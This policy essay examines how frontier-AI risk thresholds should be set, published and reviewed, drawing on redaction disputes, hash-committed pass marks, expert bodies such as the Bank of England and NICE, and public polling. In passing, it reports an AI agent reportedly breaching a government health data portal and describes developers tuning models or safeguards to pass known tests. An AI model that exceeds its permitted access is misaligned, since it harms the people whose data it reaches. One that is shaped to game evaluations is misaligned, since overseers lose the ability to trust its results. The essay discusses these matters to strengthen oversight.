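Some tests are harmless to publish but lose their value once they are known. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers can end up in the training data. A high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. A developer could also adjust its safeguards until they worked in a published simulation but not elsewhere.

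Trade secrets can matter for safety as well as profit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions to METR's study by arguing that the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up theirs. If he is right, publishing them would have led to dangerous models sooner. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

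Governments classify much of what they know about weapons. A tester who uses classified facts to judge a model's answers may break the law by publishing those facts. Even the choice of questions could reveal which weapon-making methods officials think would work.

Each of these reasons covers only some of what a developer might want to hide.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What should usually stay public |
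|---|---|---|
| Biological hazard | Test questions, detailed results, technical parts of the reasoning | Wording, pass mark, overall result |
| Cyber hazard | Exploits and the systems they affect, until a fix is in place | Wording, pass mark, overall result |
| Spoiled tests | Questions and simulations still in use | Wording, pass mark, results, most of the reasoning |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and internal data in the results or reasoning | Wording, pass mark, the ruling |
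| Classification | Classified facts in the test, results or reasoning | Wording, the ruling and, in most cases, the pass mark |

Knowing that the pass mark is 24 doesn't help anyone make a pathogen, so a good reason to hide the 40 problems doesn't justify hiding the pass mark. Publishing a pass mark can also show that a model came close to it, as Opus 4.5 did with a biological uplift of 1.97 against Anthropic's warning level of 2.

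Hiding a pass mark from a developer is easier to justify before an outside body tests its model. A developer that knows the limit is 24 might adjust the model until it scores 23, much as the auditors in Gujarat reported emissions just below the legal limit. But this justifies secrecy only until the test is over, and it doesn't apply to a developer that sets its own pass mark, because that developer already knows the number.

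### The argument from publicity

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted keeping rules secret from the people who must follow them among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Secret thresholds also affect people who have no duty to follow them. Someone at risk from a biological attack can't object that a threshold is too lenient without knowing what it is. Publicity, Daniels and Sabin's first condition for health insurers, likewise serves to let affected people object.

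A secret criterion can also change without outsiders noticing. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, in August, Anthropic acknowledged its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but ruled that they didn't meet the new threshold. Because of that possible uplift, the models might have met the old threshold.

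Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But if both versions had been secret, the public would have learned only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy online, so critics can compare the wording and argue that the company loosened it.

Complete publicity would make some useful policies impossible, though. A city can't announce the dates of surprise restaurant inspections, for example. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that secrecy can be legitimate if the decision to keep something secret is public and open to challenge. The city can openly debate whether to hold surprise inspections, how often to hold them and who should check that inspectors aren't targeting their enemies.

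Anthropic meets much of the first requirement by publishing its redaction policy and disclosing each redaction in its risk reports. It meets less of the second, because critics can complain but no one outside the company can order it to restore a redacted passage. The White House does worse on both, because it keeps its testing framework confidential and its testing centre no longer publishes model assessments.

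One difficulty with Gutmann and Thompson's approach is that people may be unable to judge a reason for secrecy without seeing the secret. Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals is plausible, but readers can't tell whether every redacted passage would have helped those rivals, so someone independent has to read the passages.

### Outside reviewers, certified summaries and delayed release

Anthropic has used outside reviewers in this way since 2025. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR read all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers also saw five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers in a full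 external review to assess whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any of them matter to a disagreement about risk.

The public benefited from this arrangement in November, when METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's posts, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

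Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer with the same access might reach a different conclusion. A second review would give readers a better reason to accept the ruling if the reviewers agreed, and would at least show the public that the evidence was ambiguous if they disagreed.

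Someone other than the developer should settle disputes about redactions. When an American government agency refuses to release a document, a judge can read it in private and decide whether the law allows the agency to withhold it. Similarly, when a reviewer wants to publish a passage and the developer objects, an AI regulator could hear the objections, read the passage in private, and decide whether it can be published.

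A third party could also certify a summary before the developer publishes it. An assessor who had read both versions of Anthropic's August report could have refused to certify "not yet by a factor of 2" unless the company added that the factor might already have exceeded 2. Adding this would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. Instead, the public waited about three months for METR's review. Certification would show only that the summary was fair, not that the threshold was set at the right level.

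Delayed release suits secrets that become less sensitive with time. AISI could publish the full design of the Zero Energy simulation when it stops using it, and a developer could release an exploit after users had installed the fix. Delay works badly for biology, where a dangerous method may still be dangerous in 20 years. Delay could work for many trade secrets if the developer committed to a release date in advance. SB 53's five-year retention rule would make such releases possible, but developers have no duty to release anything.

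### A pass mark lodged before the test

A developer can also prove that it chose its pass mark before a certain date, without revealing the number until later. Suppose it decides that 24 correct answers out of 40 will count as crossing the threshold. It writes this in a file, along with the model version, the tools the model may use, the number of runs and how to count refusals.

The developer then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and records the code in a regulator's public register before the test. Anyone who later receives the file can run the same function and check that the codes match. If the developer changed 24 to 28, the code would be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under a modern hash function.

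The file also needs a long random string of characters. Otherwise, someone who guessed the rest of its contents could try every pass mark from 0 to 40 and see which one produced the published code.

Suppose the model solves 26 problems. When the developer publishes the file, everyone can see that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer can't claim that the pass mark was 28 all along, or decide after seeing the answers that refusals should count as failures.

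The deposit wouldn't stop the developer from choosing a lenient pass mark, such as 38, at the start. It would at least reveal that choice afterwards, so critics could object, although the model might already be on sale.

A dishonest developer could also run the test privately before lodging the file, see the score of 26 and then choose 28 as the pass mark. Or it could lodge several files with different pass marks and open only the most convenient one. The regulator could prevent the second trick by accepting only one deposit for each model and threshold, and by keeping a sealed copy of the file in case the developer refused to open it.

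Secret repeat runs are harder to prevent. A model that has a 60% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, has about a 43% chance of scoring below 24 on a single run. If the developer runs the test four times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a reported score below 24 rises to about 90%. The developer might promise in the sealed file to run the test only once, but outsiders would need the complete test logs to verify that.

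An independent tester could solve most of these problems by holding the 40 questions until the developer had deposited its pass mark, then running the test itself. The developer would have no early results to guide that choice, and the tester would know how many times the test had been run. The tester would also need enough access to draw out the model's full abilities, because a model that scored 20 on a weak test would pass under any mark above 20, even one deposited honestly.

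## What do existing expert bodies with power to set limits show?

Governments have given expert bodies a say over other contested limits, and four of these bodies offer evidence about when people accept this. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS). The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded, sets international limits on substances in food. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises on research that someone could misuse to cause a pandemic.

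The records of existing expert bodies suggest that people accept their power to set limits most readily when elected politicians set the goal, the public can see the results, the experts give their reasons, and someone can overrule them. In frontier AI, politicians haven't agreed on a goal, and results are very hard to see.

| | Monetary Policy Committee | NICE | Codex | NSABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
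| Who sets the goal | Parliament; the Treasury defines the inflation target | Parliament and ministers | Member states, within a programme of two UN agencies | The US government |
| Who sets the limit | The committee sets the interest rate | NICE until 2026; ministers now direct the standard cost threshold | Member states, after expert advice | The government and journals decide; the board recommends |
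| Who chooses members | Ministers choose most of them | NICE recruits its committees | Governments send delegates; UN agencies convene the scientists | The US health secretary |
| Conflict rules | Members disclose interests and face limits on trading | Members declare interests and may have to leave a discussion | Scientists declare interests; delegates represent their governments | Federal ethics rules |
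| Published reasons | Minutes, with each member's vote | Guidance that explains each recommendation | Scientific assessments and session reports | Findings, including dissent |
| Appeal | None; court challenges are rare | To a panel, on limited grounds | None within Codex | None, but the board can reconsider a revised paper |
| Who can override | The Treasury, with Parliament's approval | Ministers, on the standard threshold | Each country, which may have to defend its rule in a trade dispute | The government |

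### The Bank of England's goal and its means

The British government adopted an inflation target in October 1992. For almost five years, the Chancellor (the finance minister) set interest rates after hearing the Bank of England's advice. A new government gave that decision to the Bank in 1997, because politicians might be tempted to set rates with the next election in mind.

It didn't let the Bank choose the target. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, describe the Bank as dependent on others for its goal but independent in its choice of instruments. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank must maintain price stability, and the Treasury must specify at least once a year what price stability means. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2%, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation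 target* (2026). The committee then sets the interest rate it thinks will get inflation there. (Not every country divides the work this way. The European Central Bank chooses its own numerical target.)

Choosing the means still involves value judgments. In May 2026, with war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said it was appropriate to tolerate above-target inflation for a while to support a weak economy, as the news site HNGN reported in *BOE Can Temporarily Tolerate Above‑Target Inflation to Support Weak U.K. Economy* (2026). Higher rates might have reduced inflation sooner, but also jobs and output. Ministers had set the 2% target, but unelected officials were deciding how much hardship to accept in returning inflation to it.

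The public can at least see how they decide. The committee's minutes record how each member voted, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) shows that the committee held rates in February by five votes to four. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor. The Bank of England (2026) published one in April, after inflation reached 3.3%.

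The Treasury can overrule the Bank, but only in the public interest and in "extreme economic circumstances". Its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power.

UK inflation averaged 7.3% a year in the three decades before the Bank of England became independent in 1997 and has averaged 2.5% since, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). Independence probably deserves some of the credit, but globalisation also held prices down for much of that time. The record since 2021 is worse. In *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee blamed high inflation partly on errors in monetary policy, including over-reliance on inadequate forecasting models. It also heard evidence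 that central bankers thought too much alike. In a regular survey, people satisfied with the Bank's handling of interest rates once outnumbered those dissatisfied by more than 50 percentage points, but by August 2023 the dissatisfied were ahead by 21 points.

The Lords still wanted to keep the Bank independent. But they saw a "democratic deficit" because its powers had grown faster than the scrutiny of them, so they proposed that Parliament review its remit and performance every five years. In September 2026 a committee of MPs opened an inquiry into whether the system still works.

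The Bank has had more trouble with goals that ministers left vague. In March 2021 the government added the transition to a net-zero economy to the economic policy that the Bank must support, as long as price stability comes first. "'Achieve net zero' does not tell our staff which bonds to trade," one senior official complained. The Lords asked the Chancellor to clarify the instruction, but he declined, saying that the committee was independent. The Bank therefore had to decide which companies were green enough, the sort of choice that delegation was supposed to leave to politicians.

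### How ministers took over NICE's threshold

NICE measures the benefit of a medicine in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health. Suppose a new drug costs the NHS £13,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs. The extra cost is £32,500 per QALY gained, which NICE compares with its threshold.

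Nobody gave NICE a threshold when the government set it up in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a general range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected its committees' past decisions in particular cases, according to a UK government impact assessment. For very rare diseases, NICE can use a higher threshold of £100,000 to £300,000, because small patient groups make medicines harder to develop and test.

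The process around the threshold is fairly open. NICE consults on draft recommendations, patients' groups can give evidence, and manufacturers and other affected groups can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly or reached an unreasonable conclusion. This comes close to what Daniels and Sabin asked of health insurers. Manufacturers hold much of the evidence about their own drugs, as AI developers do about their models, so NICE has academic teams check what manufacturers submit.

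The range stayed the same for more than 20 years, while inflation reduced its real value. In October 2025, the drug industry's trade association published *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. That December, the government agreed to raise the range to between £25,000 and £35,000. The drug in the example would have been too expensive under the old range but could pass under the new one.

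The UK government's consultation on a new power, *Changes to NICE regulations*, explained that ministers had no clear way to make the change themselves. In its response to the consultation, the government confirmed that ministers would be able to direct NICE on its core threshold, and that NICE would no longer have to consult the public on the resulting changes in method. NICE (2026) announced in April that the new range was in force.

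NICE didn't contest the change to its threshold. It wrote beforehand that in a tax-funded health service "it is right that the elected government makes decisions on overall spend levels". This is a strong argument, because a higher threshold commits public money, and voters can remove a government that spends it badly but can't remove NICE's committees.

The reasons for the change are more doubtful. The announcement coincided with a deal with the United States to avoid tariffs on medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*. The blogger occamresearch argues in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* that trade negotiations drove the decision and that nobody first reviewed what else the NHS could have done with the money. The blog is partisan, but the government also says in its own impact assessment that the threshold should reflect more than health economics, including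 its plans for the life sciences industry. If the NHS could gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000 (an invented figure), the £32,500 it spent on one QALY from the new drug would have bought more than two.

The practical effect of the new range may be small. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and analysts expect the new range to add three to five, according to Healthcare Management's *Government confirms changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds*. The consultation is weak evidence of public opinion. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* reports that 57% of 203 respondents disagreed with limiting the ministers' power to the standard threshold. Some may have wanted ministers to control other thresholds too, and others may have wanted them to control none.

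### A food limit that passed by two votes

Codex limits began as voluntary standards, but they gained force when the World Trade Organization's agreements took effect in the mid-1990s. Under those agreements, a national food rule based on a Codex standard is presumed to comply with trade law. A country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically if an exporting country brings a dispute.

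Codex members normally decide by consensus, but they couldn't reach one on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat. A committee of independent scientists had concluded that small residues in meat would not harm people. The United States pressed for a vote in 2011, and members voted on whether to use a secret ballot to decide whether to hold one, as *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) describes. They adopted no limit that year.

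In July 2012, Codex members approved limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. Codex had 185 member countries at the time, so only 37% of them voted for limits that had consequences in trade law for all of them.

The two sides drew opposite lessons. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) counted the vote among actions that affirmed the importance of science and established procedure. The European Union's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) called the process regrettable and argued that standards must be universally accepted to apply universally. The EU kept its 1996 ban on growth promoters. China, India and Russia had also opposed the limits, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012).

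I think both sides had a point. The scientists could say whether the residues were safe to eat, and nobody had produced a better assessment. But countries also disagreed about whether a government could refuse the drug because its citizens didn't want their meat produced that way, even if the residues were safe, and a vote on the residue limit couldn't settle that.

### Advice on bird flu that changed in four months

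In the autumn of 2011, two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health submitted papers about making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals leave out key details, because someone might use them to create a dangerous virus. The board couldn't order this, but *Nature* and *Science* held the papers back.

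A panel convened by the World Health Organization disagreed in February 2012 and supported full publication. NSABB looked at revised versions at the end of March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision.

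The board had new evidence from additional influenza experts, unpublished data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought members now better understood how the work could help public health, because his team had explained how few mutations circulating viruses would need to spread more easily. The government had also announced a new policy on risky research the day before the decision, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

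This was probably partly a model of how to revise a judgment and partly a sign that the first judgment was hasty. The board published the six dissenters' arguments, which let outsiders see that the risk was still in dispute. But the recommendation went to both the health secretary and the head of the agency that had funded the research, and that agency had an interest in seeing the research published.

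The order of events mattered too. An advisory body that first recommends withholding papers can change its mind later with a few months' delay, but it can't take the information back once the papers are published.

### When people have accepted delegated authority

These four bodies suggest why some expert decisions provoke less resistance than others. They can't prove a general rule, because there are only four of them and all are well known and survived long enough to be worth studying.

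When politicians set the goal, experts don't have to defend it. The Bank of England's critics mostly argue about whether it hit its 2% inflation target, and people who dislike the target can complain to the Chancellor. NICE managed for two decades without a threshold chosen by ministers, so expert bodies can work without one, but ministers took control of the threshold once it mattered enough to the government. In Codex, members disagreed about the goal itself, and many countries on the losing side kept their bans.

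Visible results help experts only when the results are good. The Bank gained confidence while inflation was low, then lost much of it within two years when inflation was high. That is how accountability should work, since the Lords and MPs could see the failure and ask what caused it.

The losing side can accept a decision more easily when the body gives its reasons, especially if it includes the minority's. The public can see how doubtful the experts were from a 5–4 vote on interest rates or a 12–6 vote on a flu paper. Reasons alone weren't enough at Codex, where the scientific assessment was public but failed to persuade almost half of those who voted.

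A formal power to override an expert body is useful even if nobody uses it. The Treasury's power over interest rates is public, limited and temporary, so everyone knows what a government would have to do to use it. There was no such power over NICE, but ministers intervened anyway. They created a new power while they were negotiating over tariffs, and removed a duty to consult in doing so.

### Does the comparison hold for frontier AI?

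The AI equivalent of the inflation target is a risk threshold, while a capability threshold is more like the interest rate. The capability threshold helps keep risk below the risk threshold, and experts may need to change it several times while the risk threshold stays the same. This suggests that elected politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the capability thresholds to a body that can revise them.

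No government has agreed on that goal. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would leave an AI regulator to work out what counts as acceptable, much as the Bank's staff had to work out which bonds were consistent with net zero. The Bank spent almost five years as an adviser, working to a published target, before it gained the power to decide. Once ministers had stated a limit, a testing institute could also start as an adviser, and ministers could judge its advice before giving it the power to decide.

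Feedback is a harder problem. The Bank gets a new inflation figure every month, and aviation regulators can count crashes. Suppose the law limits the chance of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator that met the limit would have about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. A regulator that let the risk rise to ten times the limit would still have about a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of which regulator the country had. Under the second regulator, it would take about 300 years for the chance of at least one catastrophe to reach 95%.

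A regulator could point to other results, such as the number of serious incidents or the accuracy of its predictions. The public could learn something about AISI's judgment from a long record of forecasts, though its wrong forecast about its Zero Energy test doesn't make it incompetent. Such a record would be weaker evidence of AISI's judgment than inflation figures are of the Bank's, because a body can predict test scores well and still misjudge how often real attackers will succeed.

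An AI committee would also find it harder to recruit independent members. The Monetary Policy Committee has four external members, and a Chancellor can look for them in universities as well as banks. AI safety evaluation has few specialists, and many of them depend on developers for access or money. An AI committee could include people who understand probability, security or public health but have never worked on AI. They could judge an argument about risk well but would be less able to notice what a developer had left out, so they would need their own technical staff.

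Some expert bodies move quickly. The Monetary Policy Committee meets at least eight times a year, and NSABB reversed its advice in less than four months. But NICE left its range alone for two decades, which would be far too slow for a cyber threshold. A committee can keep up with rapid change if it only has to adjust the means, but it would slow down badly if its members had to argue about acceptable risk every time a developer released a model.

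### What an AI threshold body could borrow

AI committees could easily adopt the practice of publishing votes. A committee that ruled on whether a model had crossed a threshold could publish each member's vote with a short explanation, leaving out dangerous details. If five members thought a model was below the Critical level and four thought it was above, the public should know that before relying on the ruling.

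Ministers could also set a limit for an AI regulator in an annual remit letter and revise it each year without a new law. The British Treasury already uses such a letter to direct the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In October 2026 the Treasury asked the committee to consider risks from frontier AI models, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), but did not specify in the letter how much risk was too much.

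The open letter could work for an AI regulator with a different trigger. The regulator might have to write one whenever a model passed a test that its staff had predicted the model would fail, or when an incident revealed an ability that evaluators had missed. In the letter, the regulator would explain what went wrong and whether any threshold needed to change.

While nobody can justify a precise number, a regulator could follow NICE's early example by ruling on individual models, publishing its reasons, and working out after several years what level of risk its decisions had implied. Politicians could then accept or change that level. A few lenient early rulings could become the standard, so the regulator would need to be free to depart from them.

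The power to override the regulator needs the most adaptation. A Treasury direction on interest rates can take effect immediately and lapse later, because the Bank can reverse a bad rate decision. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. An order to hold a model back could therefore take effect immediately and expire unless the legislature approves it, but an order to release a model against the regulator's ruling should wait until the legislature has voted.

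## Should the public and states without frontier developers have a say?

The public and states without frontier developers have a good claim to a say in how much risk a threshold allows, and a weaker claim to a say in rulings on particular models. They would suffer many of the consequences if a threshold were too lenient, but no one who sets thresholds today needs their agreement. Philosophers disagree about whether being at risk is enough to give someone a say.

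### Affected by a threshold, or subject to it?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they can't control.

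The principle has a circularity problem, because who should take part in a decision can depend on what is decided. People in Kenya may be safe from American models if the United States sets a very strict biological threshold, but at risk if it sets a lenient one, so they would have a claim to take part only if the threshold turned out to be lenient. The political philosopher Robert Goodin avoided this in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

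Almost everyone meets that description. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) accepts that the natural result is a worldwide electorate that votes on everything. Goodin thinks including people with nothing at stake does little harm, because if they vote only on their interests, their votes will be random and won't affect the outcome. He also concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have limited sympathy for strangers.

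The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom a rule binds. Its defenders argue that a person who must obey a law or face punishment has a special claim to help make it. (Tourists are an awkward case, since they have to obey a country's traffic laws but can't vote there.)

Suppose an American threshold applies to a model that people in Kenya can use. Under the all-affected principle, Kenyans have a claim to a say in setting the threshold if someone could use the model to attack them or if their hospitals depend on it. Under the all-subjected principle, they have no claim, because the threshold binds only the developer. Strictly applied, this second principle would also exclude most Americans, although they can reply that American law in general binds them.

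The two principles differ less when a government restricts users. The export control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order legally bound Anthropic, but its purpose was to stop foreigners from using the models, so foreign users could plausibly claim to be subject to it.

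*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad version of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it can't determine who belongs in a democratic unit, which is what people wanted the principle for. If everyone has a claim to vote on everything, a Kenyan has as much claim to vote on American school lunches as on American biological thresholds.

One solution, which *Future People, the All Affected Principle* discusses, is to give people more influence when they have more at stake. This would distinguish capability thresholds from lower-stakes decisions, such as those about school lunches. But a developer's shareholders have a lot of money at stake, so the rule might give them more influence than most of the people the developer's models endanger. The rule would work better if it counted only some stakes, such as the risk of death or the loss of an essential service.

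A published method for making a pathogen could endanger people born decades from now, who can't vote today. Goodin suggests appointing guardians for people who can't represent themselves, as courts do for young heirs. A body that sets thresholds could appoint someone to argue for future generations, though nobody could ask those generations whether that person represented them well.

### A release with costs and benefits abroad

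Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits of 100 to the developer's home state and cause expected harm of 120, with 30 at home and 90 abroad. (The units are invented and put money and lives on one scale.) If the home state counts only the harm within its borders, it gets a net benefit of 100 − 30 = 70 and approves the release. But when the harm abroad is included, the total is 100 − 120 = −20, so the release does more harm than good.

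If the model also brings benefits of 60 to other countries, the global total becomes 160 − 120 = 40, and the answer reverses. Other states still lose 30 between them, but the home state could compensate them fully and keep 40.

The home state may also choose weaker safeguards than the world needs. Suppose stronger safeguards would reduce the home state's benefits by 20 and halve the harm everywhere.

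| | Home state | Other states | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no benefits abroad | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0 − 90 = −90 | −20 |
| Release with benefits of 60 abroad | 100 − 30 = 70 | 60 − 90 = −30 | 40 |
| The same release with stronger safeguards | 80 − 15 = 65 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 80 |

The safeguards double the model's net value to the world, but a government that counts only its own citizens will reject them because they reduce its gain from 70 to 65.

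Other states also won't agree among themselves. In the version without stronger safeguards, one foreign state might get 50 of the benefits and 20 of the harm, while another gets 10 of the benefits and 70 of the harm. The first gains 30 overall and wants the release, while the second loses 60 and wants a stricter threshold. If the home state and these two each had one vote, the release would pass by two to one. If each had a veto, the second foreign state would block the release, even though its total benefits exceed its total harm.

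At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, and Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption from the export controls, according to DW. India and Britain didn't necessarily want weaker safeguards, but both objected to losing a useful model because of a decision they hadn't made. Giving other states a say could therefore loosen some restrictions as well as tighten others.

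### What people tell pollsters

Polls consistently find that people want caution. Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together. Verasight, a survey company, published *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Ukrainian site IRTAFax describes a poll about a pause that Public First ran for Politico in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain.

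| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% would keep them; 9% would put speed first |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered US voters | Should regulation give priority to protecting the public or to promoting innovation? | 80% the public; 19% innovation |
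| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% support |
| Public First, September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Should work on more powerful AI pause, or continue for its benefits? | 45–51% pause; 31–40% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% support |

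The wording of the questions probably explains some of these large majorities. Few people would oppose blocking a system "found to pose a risk", but every frontier model poses some risk, and the question doesn't specify how much is too much or who would decide. Gallup's question is more informative because it includes a downside. Public First gave respondents a reason for each side, and support for caution was much lower, though it asked about a pause, which is a bigger demand than a rule.

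A poll's sponsor may also have an interest in the result. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters think companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled. The institute advocates for AI regulation, so this is weaker evidence than a similar result from a neutral pollster.

People agree much less about who should decide. In the May poll, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the federal government and 39% said state governments. An earlier Fox News poll, described by Balara (2025), found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development but were divided over who should regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done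 too little to regulate AI. But most doubt that government policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

Independent bodies get more support. Verasight found that 89% of Americans wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports another survey, from spring 2024, in which majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain. The experts who preferred mixed panels to companies or governments alone seem fairly close to public opinion on this.

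Americans are almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries. In the May poll, 51% wanted it to coordinate and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured independence.

Pew Research Center surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May for *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to do so, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A different set of 25 countries had put the EU first in 2025, so the 2026 results don't show that the world prefers China. They do suggest that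 a threshold set by the United States wouldn't automatically have much authority in Bangladesh or Peru.

None of these polls measured how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. They are good evidence that the public wants independent checks, but they don't show where a threshold should be.

### Can the public judge, and in time?

Most people know too little about virology or network security to design a test, but that is a weak reason to exclude them from deciding how much risk is acceptable.

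A citizens' assembly could make that choice more carefully than a poll can. In 2016, Ireland chose 99 citizens at random and gave them months to hear evidence about abortion law, among other subjects. They recommended a major change to the abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters approved it in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly on AI could hear from developers, evaluators and people who depend on the models, then choose between accepting a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a severe attack.

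An assembly of that size would usually reflect a clear public preference. If 60% of the public favoured the stricter limit, a random group of 99 would have about a 2% chance of containing a majority against it. But members may change their minds as they learn more, which is much of the reason for holding an assembly. The organisers also choose the experts and the options, so they could steer the result as easily as a scientific panel could.

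Secrecy is less of an obstacle to public participation than it seems, because people can choose a level of risk without seeing the questions in a biological test. They do need honest estimates of the harm each option would prevent and the burdens it would impose.

Speed is a better objection to involving the public in rulings, since no assembly could have met, learned about the issue and decided in the 25 days OpenAI took to rule on Astra. An assembly could instead review how much risk is acceptable every year or two.

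### What other states can claim

International law gives states some protection from harm that starts in another country. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private company's smelter in Canada had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state has no right to permit activity on its territory that causes serious damage by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions, but it had the authority to do so only because both governments had agreed to the arbitration.

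AI models have already caused harm across borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia could argue by analogy with Trail Smelter that the United States has a duty to stop its companies from causing such harm. The analogy is weaker for misuse, because a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the harm. Trail Smelter also dealt with years of damage that scientists could measure. Most of the harm that thresholds are supposed to prevent, such as a pandemic, hasn't happened and may never happen, so a state can't present clear evidence of injury.

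The Pulp Mills case is more useful for future risks. Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first notifying their joint river commission. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult, but not its duty to prevent pollution. The Court didn't order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already running. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border.

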